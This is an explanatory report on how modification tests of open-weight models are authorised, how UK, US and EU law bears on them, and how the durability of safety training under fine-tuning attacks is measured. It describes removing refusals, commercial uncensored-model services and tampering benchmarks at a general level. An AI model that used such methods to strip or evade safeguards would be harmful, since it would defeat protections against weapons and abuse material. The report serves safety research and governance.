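The accountable body matters most because it has to answer for the rest, but it needn't be the developer. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies decide which researchers get access to hosted models. Each organisation would take responsibility for any misuse by the people it authorised, which the company could trace through the organisation's access keys. The University of Michigan already does something similar for research on Meta's social media data. Downloaded weights have no access keys, so a body that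 approves a modification test has to keep its own records of who used the altered copy.

A written scope also keeps a test from growing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy expects security researchers to take only the actions "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists. The same restraint suits modification tests. A team that wants to know how cheaply somebody could remove a model's refusals has no reason to train the copy in virology once the refusals are gone. Readers can use the scope to check whether the team stopped there.

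Zhang's proposal that evaluators specify the attacker in advance serves a similar purpose. A team that writes its threat model after the test can describe whichever attacker fits the result. The threat model also limits what the team needs to build, because a test that assumes a lone amateur with a gaming computer doesn't require the most capable harmful model a well-funded laboratory could produce.

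These documents commit a particular organisation to specific statements, which the words "authorised red team" on a website do not. Outsiders can verify some of the statements, and any that turn out to be false can embarrass the organisation. The documents can't prove that nobody secretly kept a copy.

### Three claims to be an authorised tester

Suppose a government institute says it is authorised to test a new open-weight model. The accountable body is easy to confirm, and the institute presumably has an official mandate. It may also have the developer's agreement. For example, CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they gave government researchers models to test. But the institute can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, so the test doesn't show that the developer agreed to it.

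The institute should be able to produce a scope for this specific test, because its general mandate to test AI models doesn't provide one. It may have good reasons not to publish its custody plan, since describing where it keeps a dangerous model would help a thief. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could read the plan in confidence. If nobody outside the institute ever sees it, the public has no check on custody and is relying on the institute's reputation, which may be reasonable.

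A student might download gpt-oss to measure how easily its refusals can be removed. The licence permits the work, and the student can accurately say that it complies with OpenAI's terms. But nobody has approved it, so the student can't accurately claim to be an authorised tester in any sense that would reassure someone asked to share hazardous test questions. With Llama 4, the student would also be breaking Meta's policy unless Meta had agreed.

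The student could strengthen the claim with little effort by having a supervisor or head of department read a short plan, agree to answer for the work and set a date for deleting the altered copy. If the student only wants to check whether the altered model still refuses questions that are already public, asking for much more would be excessive. A supervisor's signature is not enough for a test that trains the model in a dangerous subject, because few supervisors can judge whether a laptop in a shared flat is a safe place to keep the resulting model.

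In the last case, SC Media reported in September 2026 that a firm sells access, through a web browser or an API, to open-weight models whose safeguards it has removed. The firm presents the service as a tool for offensive cyber work, red teaming and testing AI agents. A co-founder says it lets defenders move faster by modelling bad actors.

A customer such as a bank's security team may have written permission to attack the bank's own network, and may want a model that doesn't refuse to help. But that permission applies to the network, and the team is using the altered model as a tool. Nobody is measuring the altered model to judge the original. In the terms of the previous section, the firm has uncensored a model for use, and the customer's red teaming doesn't turn the service into a modification test.

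Most of the six pieces of information are also missing. A service open to any paying customer has no scope, threat model or end date for each job. SC Media reports that the firm had not yet introduced robust identity verification, so it can't know whether a customer who claims to be a red teamer has a client. Unlike people who upload altered models, the firm keeps the weights on its own servers and could cut off a customer who misuses them. Customers can also set their own restrictions, but a malicious customer is unlikely to do so.

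The firm could make the claim checkable by verifying its customers' identities, asking each for a letter from the organisation whose systems they mean to attack, confirming the letter with that organisation, and ending access when the job ends. Security companies that test networks already need such a letter before they start, so a legitimate customer could supply one. SC Media notes that some cybersecurity firms value services of this kind while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves, so a legitimate market seems to exist.

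### Does this favour insiders?

A serious objection to asking for any of this is that only people with the right employer and the right friends will find an accountable body easily. Experience with hosted models supports the objection. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes received no reply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, adds that researchers may worry that annoying a company will hurt their chances of being hired there.

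The authors drew this evidence from informal conversations with each other and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It leaves out people who never started such research because they feared the consequences, so it may understate the problem. Paperwork burdens only those who comply with it. An attacker who downloads a model won't write a custody plan, and if honest researchers give up, the attacker may learn things about the model that nobody else knows.

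Open weights partly address this concern by removing the worst form of favouritism, in which a company shuts a critic out of its hosted model. The company can't take back a file that the critic has already downloaded. An outsider can run a basic test on gpt-oss and publish the score without being on anyone's list of approved testers. The six pieces of information matter only when the outsider asks others to hand over hazardous material or to trust a claim of supervision.

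These conditions also concern the work rather than the person doing it. Longpre and colleagues adopt the principle, from earlier work on social media, that a safe harbour should set conditions for access instead of choosing who gets it. Someone without a doctorate can write a scope and keep to an end date. Reviewers can help by publishing their criteria, answering within a fixed time, giving reasons for refusals and hearing appeals. Longpre and colleagues recommend all four practices for company access programmes.

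This works well for scope, threat model and reporting, but less well for custody and the accountable body. Secure storage costs money, and an independent researcher has to persuade an organisation to take responsibility for someone it doesn't know. Longpre and colleagues admit that delegation would achieve little if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. They suggest starting with the partners of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers, along with trusted universities abroad and non-profits such as EleutherAI.

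Outside approval seems unnecessary for tests that only remove refusals from a model that is already public, because one more private copy adds so little risk. This argument against requiring approval is much weaker for tests that make a model better at biology or hacking. Requiring approval for those tests will prevent some capable outsiders from running them, but reviewers concerned about this can offer them supervised access to a secure laboratory instead of a copy to take home.

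## What the law permits a tester to make and keep

A tester can have the developer's licence, a promise not to sue and a university's approval and still commit a crime, because nobody who gives these permissions can waive the criminal law. The risk is greatest with models that make images. Harmful text produced during a test is usually legal to create and keep, but if an image model produces a sexual image of a child, the tester may have committed one offence by creating it and another by keeping it.

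### The British offence

The clearest statute on what a tester may make and keep is the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so a file of model weights qualifies.

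The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published that May, explains that offenders were fine-tuning ordinary image models to produce child sexual abuse images and selling the altered models. Parliament was closing a gap in the law, which already banned the images but not the models. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces the law on images back to 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A 2009 Act covers some images that don't look like photographs. One criminal lawyer quoted in the article warns that AI images increasingly fall somewhere between the two, which may leave it unclear which offence applies. This uncertainty doesn't help a tester, because the image would be illegal under either offence.

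The factsheet also says that the new offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of section 72 supports this for an ordinary image model, because its developer did not make it to produce abuse images, even if someone could misuse it that way. A tester who alters the model to find out whether it can produce such images is in a weaker position, because the alteration is meant to get the model to produce them. The tester could argue that the altered copy was made for measurement, not use. No court has yet ruled on this argument, and another part of the Act counts against it by giving ministers the power to create a testing defence to this offence. Parliament would hardly have included that power if it thought the offence never covered testing.

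Section 72 has its own defences. One protects people who received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects people who possessed or supplied the model without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was, unless they made or adapted it. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies and people who work for Ofcom, the communications regulator, or help it with its online safety functions.

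The defence that looks most useful to a researcher covers anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A test that leads a developer to fix a model might well prevent crimes, but the researcher would have to prove that purpose in court, and the government doesn't seem to think such a defence is enough for testers. The law on images already had a similar defence when the Home Office, in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), described companies that wanted to test for illegal imagery as "legally blocked" or at significant legal risk.

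A site that hosts models for its users has more protection than the people who upload them. It commits no offence by storing an illegal generator if it didn't know what the file was and, once it finds out, promptly removes the file or disables access to it.

### Which offences are in force

The official copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dated 25 August 2026 still marked sections 72 to 74 as not in force. Under the Act's commencement section, the Secretary of State decides when the offence starts in England and Wales, the Scottish Ministers decide for Scotland, and the Department of Justice decides for Northern Ireland. The same altered model could therefore become illegal to possess in England months before it does in Scotland.

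The table shows the position at that date for three things a tester might do in England.

| What the tester does | In force in August 2026? | Could ministers' testing defence cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes or keeps an illegal image of a child | Yes, under older laws | Yes |
| Adapts or keeps a model for making such images | No | Yes |
| Makes or supplies a tool for producing fake intimate images | Yes, since 29 June 2026 | Only if ministers add the offence to the list |

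A tester can't assume that the August position still holds. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 6 November as the starting date for several new pornography offences, which also cover AI-made images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. Anyone with a legitimate reason to possess the image has a defence to those offences, but section 72 has no such general defence. Under the older law, a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child but not to making one, and an image model makes a new image with each such output.

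The last row of the table shows an odd gap in the defences ministers can create. Section 99 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Parliament let ministers give testers a defence to creating such an image of an adult, but not to the section 99 offence. A tester could therefore have permission to create the image but not to adapt a model to produce it.

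The tester would have two arguments in the meantime. Section 99 applies only if a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the tester made the tool for that use. The tester also has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used on people who haven't consented. A tester with secure storage and a short list of users could plausibly show this. Possessing the tool is not an offence under section 99. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police forces guidance on the offence, so they may already be investigating cases.

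### How ministers could authorise a tester

Supporters of the testing defence worried about the images a test might produce. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a speaker in the House of Lords warning that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing". The government had first proposed a power to authorise tests of abuse-image generators. In November 2025 it replaced this with a power that also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

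Section 111, which contains the power, has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Ministers must first write regulations, consulting the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters that fall within their powers. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the draft before the Secretary of State can authorise particular people to test. No such regulations appear to exist yet, so nobody can hold an authorisation.

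Parliament would not vote on individual authorisations. The *Delegated powers memorandum* defends this by saying that choosing testers and setting technical conditions is essentially a contractual or regulatory matter. The list of testers may also change, and a slow procedure could leave a period when nobody can test a new kind of generator. This is a reasonable argument for speed, but section 111 doesn't require ministers to publish the names of those they authorise. Without a public list, it would be hard for outsiders to check a claim to be an authorised tester.

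The regulations may let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation and vary, suspend or withdraw it. Ministers may also charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, and these fees might deter a small research group more than a large developer. Breaking a condition could be a new criminal offence, punishable only by a fine.

Testers who break a condition may risk more than that limit suggests. Suppose an authorised tester copies an altered model onto an unapproved laptop. The fine would be for breaking the condition, but the regulations will also have to settle whether the tester keeps the defence to the underlying offence. Without that defence, the tester could face up to five years in prison for possessing the model, once section 72 is in force. A sensible scheme would distinguish minor breaches, such as a late report, from those that put the material at risk.

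An authorisation could probably cover changing a model's weights. Section 111 applies to activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology may be used to create prohibited material. Adapting a model to see what it can then produce seems to fit that description, and the offences the defence can cover include adapting a model. But ministers could still make it a condition that testers examine models only as released, which would remove most of the value of testing an open-weight model.

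In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, as examples of bodies it might authorise. The announcement doesn't mention universities, although section 111 is broad enough to include them. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

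### American law on locks and break-ins

In the United States, most of the legal debate about AI red teaming has concerned two laws against hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Both laws matter to people who test a company's hosted chatbot, but much less to people who test a copy of a model on their own machine.

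The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers petitioned for an exemption to protect them when they study whether AI systems are trustworthy, including by looking for bias, other harmful outputs and security flaws. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Department of Justice and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office asking for specific protections for AI research.

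The Librarian refused the exemption, partly because the Copyright Office had concluded that researchers didn't need it for their usual methods. The Office considered three of these methods, none of which breaks Section 1201 on its own: using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which advocates for more protection, welcomes this reasoning but admits that a clarification is weaker than an exemption. A researcher who receives a threatening letter can cite the Copyright Office's view but can't point to a rule that specifically protects AI research. Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

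None of the three methods involves changing weights, but the Office's reasoning seems to apply to that too. Refusal training doesn't control access to the weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can already read and change them. If a prompt that defeats the refusals doesn't break an access control, it is hard to see why retraining the model would. A developer that published its weights in encrypted form and gave the key only to certain users would have a better case against someone who broke the encryption.

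How computer-misuse law applies depends on who owns the computer. A company decides who may use its servers, so a researcher who returns under a new name after a ban may be using them without permission, even though the Copyright Office sees no breach of Section 1201. A tester who runs downloaded weights on a university machine needs the university's permission to use the machine, not the developer's, even if the tester breaks the model's licence.

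The law applies again if the test reaches beyond that machine. For example, a tester might break into a server to obtain unreleased weights, or let an altered model probe a stranger's network during a cyber evaluation. The law would treat either act like any other intrusion, and the public availability of the model's weights would be no defence.

Neither hacking law affects whether the images a model produces are legal. Federal law forbids possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that people can't tell from pictures of a real child. It offers a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might help a tester whose model produced one unexpectedly, but a tester couldn't rely on it for an experiment meant to produce them. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted anything like the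 British testing defence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says existing protections for security research may not cover testing for synthetic intimate imagery, because such testing is not necessarily a "security" activity.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act raises the separate question of whether someone who changes a model takes on the duties of the company that made it. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce the risks.

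In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model counts as a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, for example, a modifier would become a provider after using more than 10²⁴. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

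Few modification tests will come near a third of the original model's training compute, because removing refusals takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Most testers will therefore not become providers, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. A company that uses a lot of compute to teach a model Finnish could become a provider, while someone who uses very little to remove all its safeguards would not. The Commission may have chosen compute because people can calculate it, whereas there is no agreed way to calculate how dangerous a modification is.

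A tester who keeps the altered copy private has a stronger argument that they are not a provider. A provider is someone who places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A laboratory that alters a model, measures it and deletes it has not supplied it to anyone. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the laboratory later uploads the altered copy for others to use, it can no longer argue that it has not supplied the model.

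The Commission's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to put enough effort into evaluations to reveal what their models can really do, which the Code calls elicitation. Their testers should at least match the efforts of likely misusers, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. The developer of an open-weight model would probably need a modification test to meet that standard.

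Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search properly and can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators should get suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This access matters most before release, when outsiders can't yet download the weights.

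The Code doesn't help much with illegal imagery. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and a developer might decide that abuse images qualify. Even then, its commitment to the Commission to test thoroughly would not be a defence to a criminal charge in a member state.

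### A university and an image model

Suppose a research group at a British university wants to know whether a published image model can be adapted to produce illegal images of children. The model's developer claims to have kept such material out of the training data, but the group suspects that this isn't enough to prevent it. The question matters because offenders already adapt ordinary models for this purpose. The most direct experiment would be to alter a copy, see whether it produces an illegal image, and keep the copy and the results so that others could check them.

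In Britain, the group can't lawfully run that experiment on its own authority. Creating even one such image is already an offence, whether or not section 72 is in force, unless the group falls within one of the narrow defences. Once section 72 is in force, the altered copy of the model will also be illegal, even if the group never runs it. If the group used illegal images to adapt the model, possessing them would be a further offence.

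Approval from an ethics committee would not change any of this, and it could extend liability to the university. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation. The head of one laboratory may not qualify, but a vice-chancellor probably would, so the university could be prosecuted alongside its staff if its vice-chancellor knowingly helped to set up the experiment.

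Moving the group's work to a partner abroad wouldn't protect the British researchers once the offence comes into force, because section 72 extends to acts that UK nationals and UK bodies carry out in other countries. It might not help the partner either. An American university could download and alter the model with little concern about hacking law, but it would face the federal ban on the images as soon as the experiment succeeded.

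A partner in the EU would probably not become a provider under the AI Act, because it would use too little computation and put nothing on the market. It would still have to check its own country's criminal law. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse let member states allow a defence for material with a scientific purpose. A test that is lawful in one member state may therefore be a crime in another, so the partner would need local legal advice before starting.

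The British group could proceed lawfully if Ofcom engaged it to help with Ofcom's online safety work. It could then rely on the defence for people assisting the regulator, provided it stayed within that work. It could also leave any testing it can't lawfully do itself to a body that ministers authorise, and ask that body for a yes-or-no answer without seeing any images.

On its own, the group could examine the developer's evidence about the training data. It could also test whether modifying the model removes its safeguards on a lawful subject that the developer also blocks, such as graphic injuries. If it does, the group could report this as evidence that the safeguards are weak in general, but not as proof that the model can produce the illegal images. A model might lose every safeguard and still do badly at something missing from its training.

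The group's best route would be to apply for authorisation once ministers have made the regulations. It can prepare now by writing a custody plan with an end date and deciding how the university would look after the staff doing the work. It should also agree with its lawyers what to do if one of its lawful tests produces an illegal image by accident. A researcher who has just seen one would find it hard to work out whether the law requires them to delete it or leave it untouched for the police.

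## How to measure whether safety training survives modification

The durability of a model's safety training is how much of the safety behaviour is left after an attacker has put a stated amount of effort into modifying the model. It is hard to measure because nobody can try every modification and two runs of the same modification can give quite different results.

### A formula for durability

This formula defines durability as a worst case:

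**D(B) = min S(a(m)), over all modifications a with cost(a) ≤ B**

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| m | The model as the developer released it |
| a | One way of modifying the model, such as a particular course of further training |
| a(m) | The altered model that results |
| S | A safety score from 0 to 1, for example the share of harmful requests a model refuses |
| cost(a) | What the modification costs the attacker, in money, computing time or some other unit |
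| B | The attacker's budget, in the same unit |
| min | The lowest score among all the modifications the attacker can afford |
| D(B) | The model's durability against an attacker with budget B |

Suppose an attacker has the budget for any one of three modifications, which leave the model refusing 90%, 60% and 20% of harmful requests (these numbers are invented). Durability at that budget is 0.2, because a competent attacker will use the modification that works best.

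An attacker with a larger budget can still do everything a smaller budget allows, so D(B) can't rise as B grows. With no budget, the attacker has only the released model, so D(0) is that model's ordinary safety score. A durability figure therefore means little without the budget, which comes from the threat model. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, for example, assumed a capable attacker.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares safeguard evaluations to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover a thief who has an hour or better tools.

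In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) similarly define a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks that use a reasonable amount of compute. They assume that no attacker will use a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, since an attacker with that much could train a new model without safeguards. This sets a rough upper limit on the compute budgets worth testing.

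Many researchers measure an attacker's effort in fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Steps are a crude unit because batches vary in size and a step takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one. The measure should also include failed attempts, so if an attacker succeeds on the fifth try, all five tries count.

The formula suits deliberate attacks. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical questions would learn more from the average result of ordinary fine-tuning, because it isn't looking for the most damaging modification within its budget. Qi and colleagues call the hospital's problem an average-case safety problem and the attacker's a worst-case security problem.

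### Why a good score is never proof

Testers can try only some of the modifications within an attacker's budget, so the lowest score they find may be higher than the true minimum but never lower. In the invented example, a team that tried only the first two modifications would report a durability of 0.6 when the true figure was 0.2. A low score is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards are weak, but a high score may only mean that the testers missed the modification that works.

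Each score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so the lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance. A team that tries 40 modifications and reports the lowest score may therefore give a figure slightly below the true value. It can correct for this by retesting the lowest-scoring model on new questions.

The choice of modifications matters more than their number, since 40 similar modifications may all fail for the same reason. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that tests limited to fine-tuning give an incomplete picture of durability because they miss other ways around the safeguards.

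### Refusal, ignorance and damage

Readers also need to know how capable the altered model still is. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but this would prevent misuse only by making the model useless.

The table shows invented results for four altered models, each made from a different released model. Before modification, all four scored 70% on a general multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. The testers then gave each altered model 100 harmful requests.

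| Altered model | Refused | Useless answers | Useful harmful answers | General test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripped | 5 | 20 | 75 | 68% |
| Still refusing | 88 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Damaged | 5 | 87 | 8 | 27% |
| Ignorant | 5 | 87 | 8 | 69% |

A tester who counts only refusals will rate the stripped, damaged and ignorant models as equally unsafe. One who counts only useful harmful answers will rate the damaged and ignorant models just as safe as the model that still refuses. A tester who uses both counts can tell that the damaged and ignorant models try to answer and fail, but not whether damage or ignorance is the cause.

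The general test distinguishes the damaged model from the ignorant one. The damaged model does little better than guessing on any subject, so the modification probably ruined it. A more careful attacker might get useful answers out of the same released model, so the count of eight is no evidence that the released model is safe. The ignorant model still does well on ordinary subjects, so it probably lacks the dangerous knowledge, perhaps because its developer filtered that material out of the pretraining text, and an attacker would have to supply it.

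### How much skill the refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines willingness and knowledge in one score, called effective dangerous capability. The score is the share of dangerous requests a model complies with, multiplied by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test on hazardous subjects from which Che and colleagues took their biology questions. The safety gap is the modified model's score minus the released model's.

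In a hypothetical example, a large model answers 60% of the WMDP questions correctly, and modifying it raises its compliance from 10% to 90%. Its effective dangerous capability, the product of accuracy and compliance, rises from 0.06 to 0.54, a gap of 0.48. If a small model answers only 30% correctly and its compliance changes by the same amount, the gap is 0.24. Both models lose their refusals equally easily, but the gap is larger for the large model because its refusals were withholding more dangerous knowledge.

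Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and the gap widened as the models got larger.

The toolkit measures compliance using 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote them, and a second model removed those it classed as safe. The team published the questions without answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. The toolkit measures knowledge by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse.

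Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of accuracy and compliance is only a proxy. A direct test would put realistic high-risk requests to the model and compare its replies with experts' answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be dangerous. Multiplying them also assumes that a model is equally knowledgeable about the requests it accepts and those it refuses. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, so it could show a safety gap of 0.2 if its compliance rose from 10% to 90%. Subtracting the guessing rate from accuracy before multiplying would fix this.

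### Zero harmful answers in 100

If a tester sends 100 independent requests to a modified model whose true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of getting no harmful answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For a true rate of 1%, this chance is 37%, so getting no harmful answers would not be surprising.

When a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, statisticians conventionally rule out only the rates of harmful answers that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the rate p gives about 3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, but not that it is zero. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

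Even a 3% rate of harmful answers matters when attackers run the model themselves and can ask as often as they like. In 100 independent attempts, they would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that the grader catches every harmful answer. Ten versions of each of ten questions don't count as 100 independent requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The result applies only to the altered model that was tested, not to models modified in other ways.

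### The same training, different results

The same modification can produce a more harmful model on one run than on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless questions and answers and saved 150 altered versions at different stages. They then tested these versions with 440 unsafe requests and scored each one's harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

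The team repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, the harm score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Someone who tested two defences once each could easily mistake a difference that size for evidence that one was better.

Repeated tests of the same altered model also gave different scores, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. One model scolded the user for a racist request in one test and complied with it in another. The altered models' scores generally varied more between tests than the original models' did.

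More random sampling raised the average harm score of the altered Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The results for different seeds overlapped so much that a team testing only one altered Llama model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Repeated training is expensive, particularly for large models. Fraser and colleagues ask paper reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more informative than one run each of five models. Their experiments cover only small models and English-language requests, so the variation between runs may differ in size for other models.

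### Who grades the answers

Altered models produce far more answers than people can read, so testers usually have another language model grade them. The grader that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 0.81 in an earlier comparison with human judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good agreement, but the grader still makes mistakes, and it may make more on replies that refuse only at the start.

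Graders also differ in what they measure. The grader Fraser and colleagues used checks whether a reply fulfils the request, not how much harm it could do. When two altered models received the same request for insults, the grader marked both replies as fulfilling it, though one was a harmless remark about the economy and the other was a list of abuse. A separate program for detecting abusive language rated the first reply 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90. A grader's score also depends on how the test questions were labelled.

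Along with the durability score, a useful report gives the budget, the number of runs, how much general ability the model kept and who or what graded the answers. With invented figures, it might read: "Within 50 hours on one graphics processor, the lowest refusal rate we found in 40 attempts was 22%. Five repeats of that modification gave rates between 22% and 31%. General ability fell from 70% to 67%. A language model graded the answers and agreed with two human readers on 93% of a sample." This lets a reader compare the result with another team's and see how hard the testers tried, without revealing how they altered the model.

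### Searching for the worst case in 21 models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study that the University of Waterloo's report describes, is the closest thing so far to a large-scale search for the minimum in the formula. It covers 21 models with up to eight billion weights each, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

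The team used nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful material, two train it on harmless material to simulate accidents, and one changes the values the model computes while it runs. The team ran 40 trials with different settings for each model and kind of tampering, about 7,500 in total. From each set of 40, it kept the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a general test.

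The limit on lost ability excludes damaged models. Without it, one Qwen model had its highest harm score when its accuracy on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%. The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and allowing a 20% loss led to higher harm scores.

The grader rated each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced an average harm score above 0.74. If safety is 1 minus harm, every model's durability was below 0.26 at this budget. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights did worse, with harm scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

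Some of the models had few safeguards even before tampering. One Mistral model had a harm score of 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after, so most of its final score was already present when its developer released it. Testers should therefore also report the score before modification.

A change in the quality of a model's answers can be mistaken for a change in how often it refuses. Hossain and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained with versions that had received further training. After tampering, the further-trained Qwen models were usually less harmful than the pretrained-only ones, but the further-trained Llama models were more harmful, mostly by a small margin. These Llama models refused about as often as the pretrained-only ones but seem to have given better answers to harmful requests.

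Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of experiments. After one kind of harmful training, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for one with eight billion.

The team also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full range of tampering while preserving the model's ability. Some did better against a weaker attack that used less training and much less harmful data. With one defence's settings adjusted, that attack left a Qwen model with a harm score of 0.07 instead of 0.56. On a Llama model, the same defence only lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harm scores were at least 0.82 whatever the settings. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.07, but a buyer would need to know how weak the attack was.

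A defence can also protect safety training from accidental damage without protecting it from deliberate attacks. One defended Llama model averaged 0.26 after harmless training, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering. The hospital might reasonably choose the defended model, but a government worried about weapons would gain nothing from it.

These results are strong evidence that the models' refusals do not reliably survive modification, since each low durability score comes from a modification that worked. They are weaker evidence about models that never learned dangerous material, which Hossain and colleagues did not focus on. The main results also rely on one harm test. Its scores across the tampered models correlated only moderately with those of three other tests (0.54 to 0.71), so a different test might have ranked the models differently.

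### Scoring the whole modification

Most testers measure a model before and after the modification and ignore what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They stop every 100 steps during a run of 500 to measure the model, and combine the results in what they call the tamper resistance integral:

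**TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt**

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the total, 500. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP's biology questions the model gets wrong at step t, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral adds up their product over the whole run. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply before adding so that a model can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Their published scores are all below 1, so they presumably divided the integral by T to get an average.

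Two hypothetical models each have a constant capability score of 0.6 over 500 steps. The first keeps a safety score of 0.7 for 400 steps and then drops to 0.3, so the average of its capability score times its safety score is 0.6 × (0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 100) / 500, or 0.37. The second drops from 0.7 to 0.3 after 50 steps and averages 0.20. Both models would score 0.18 if tested only at the end.

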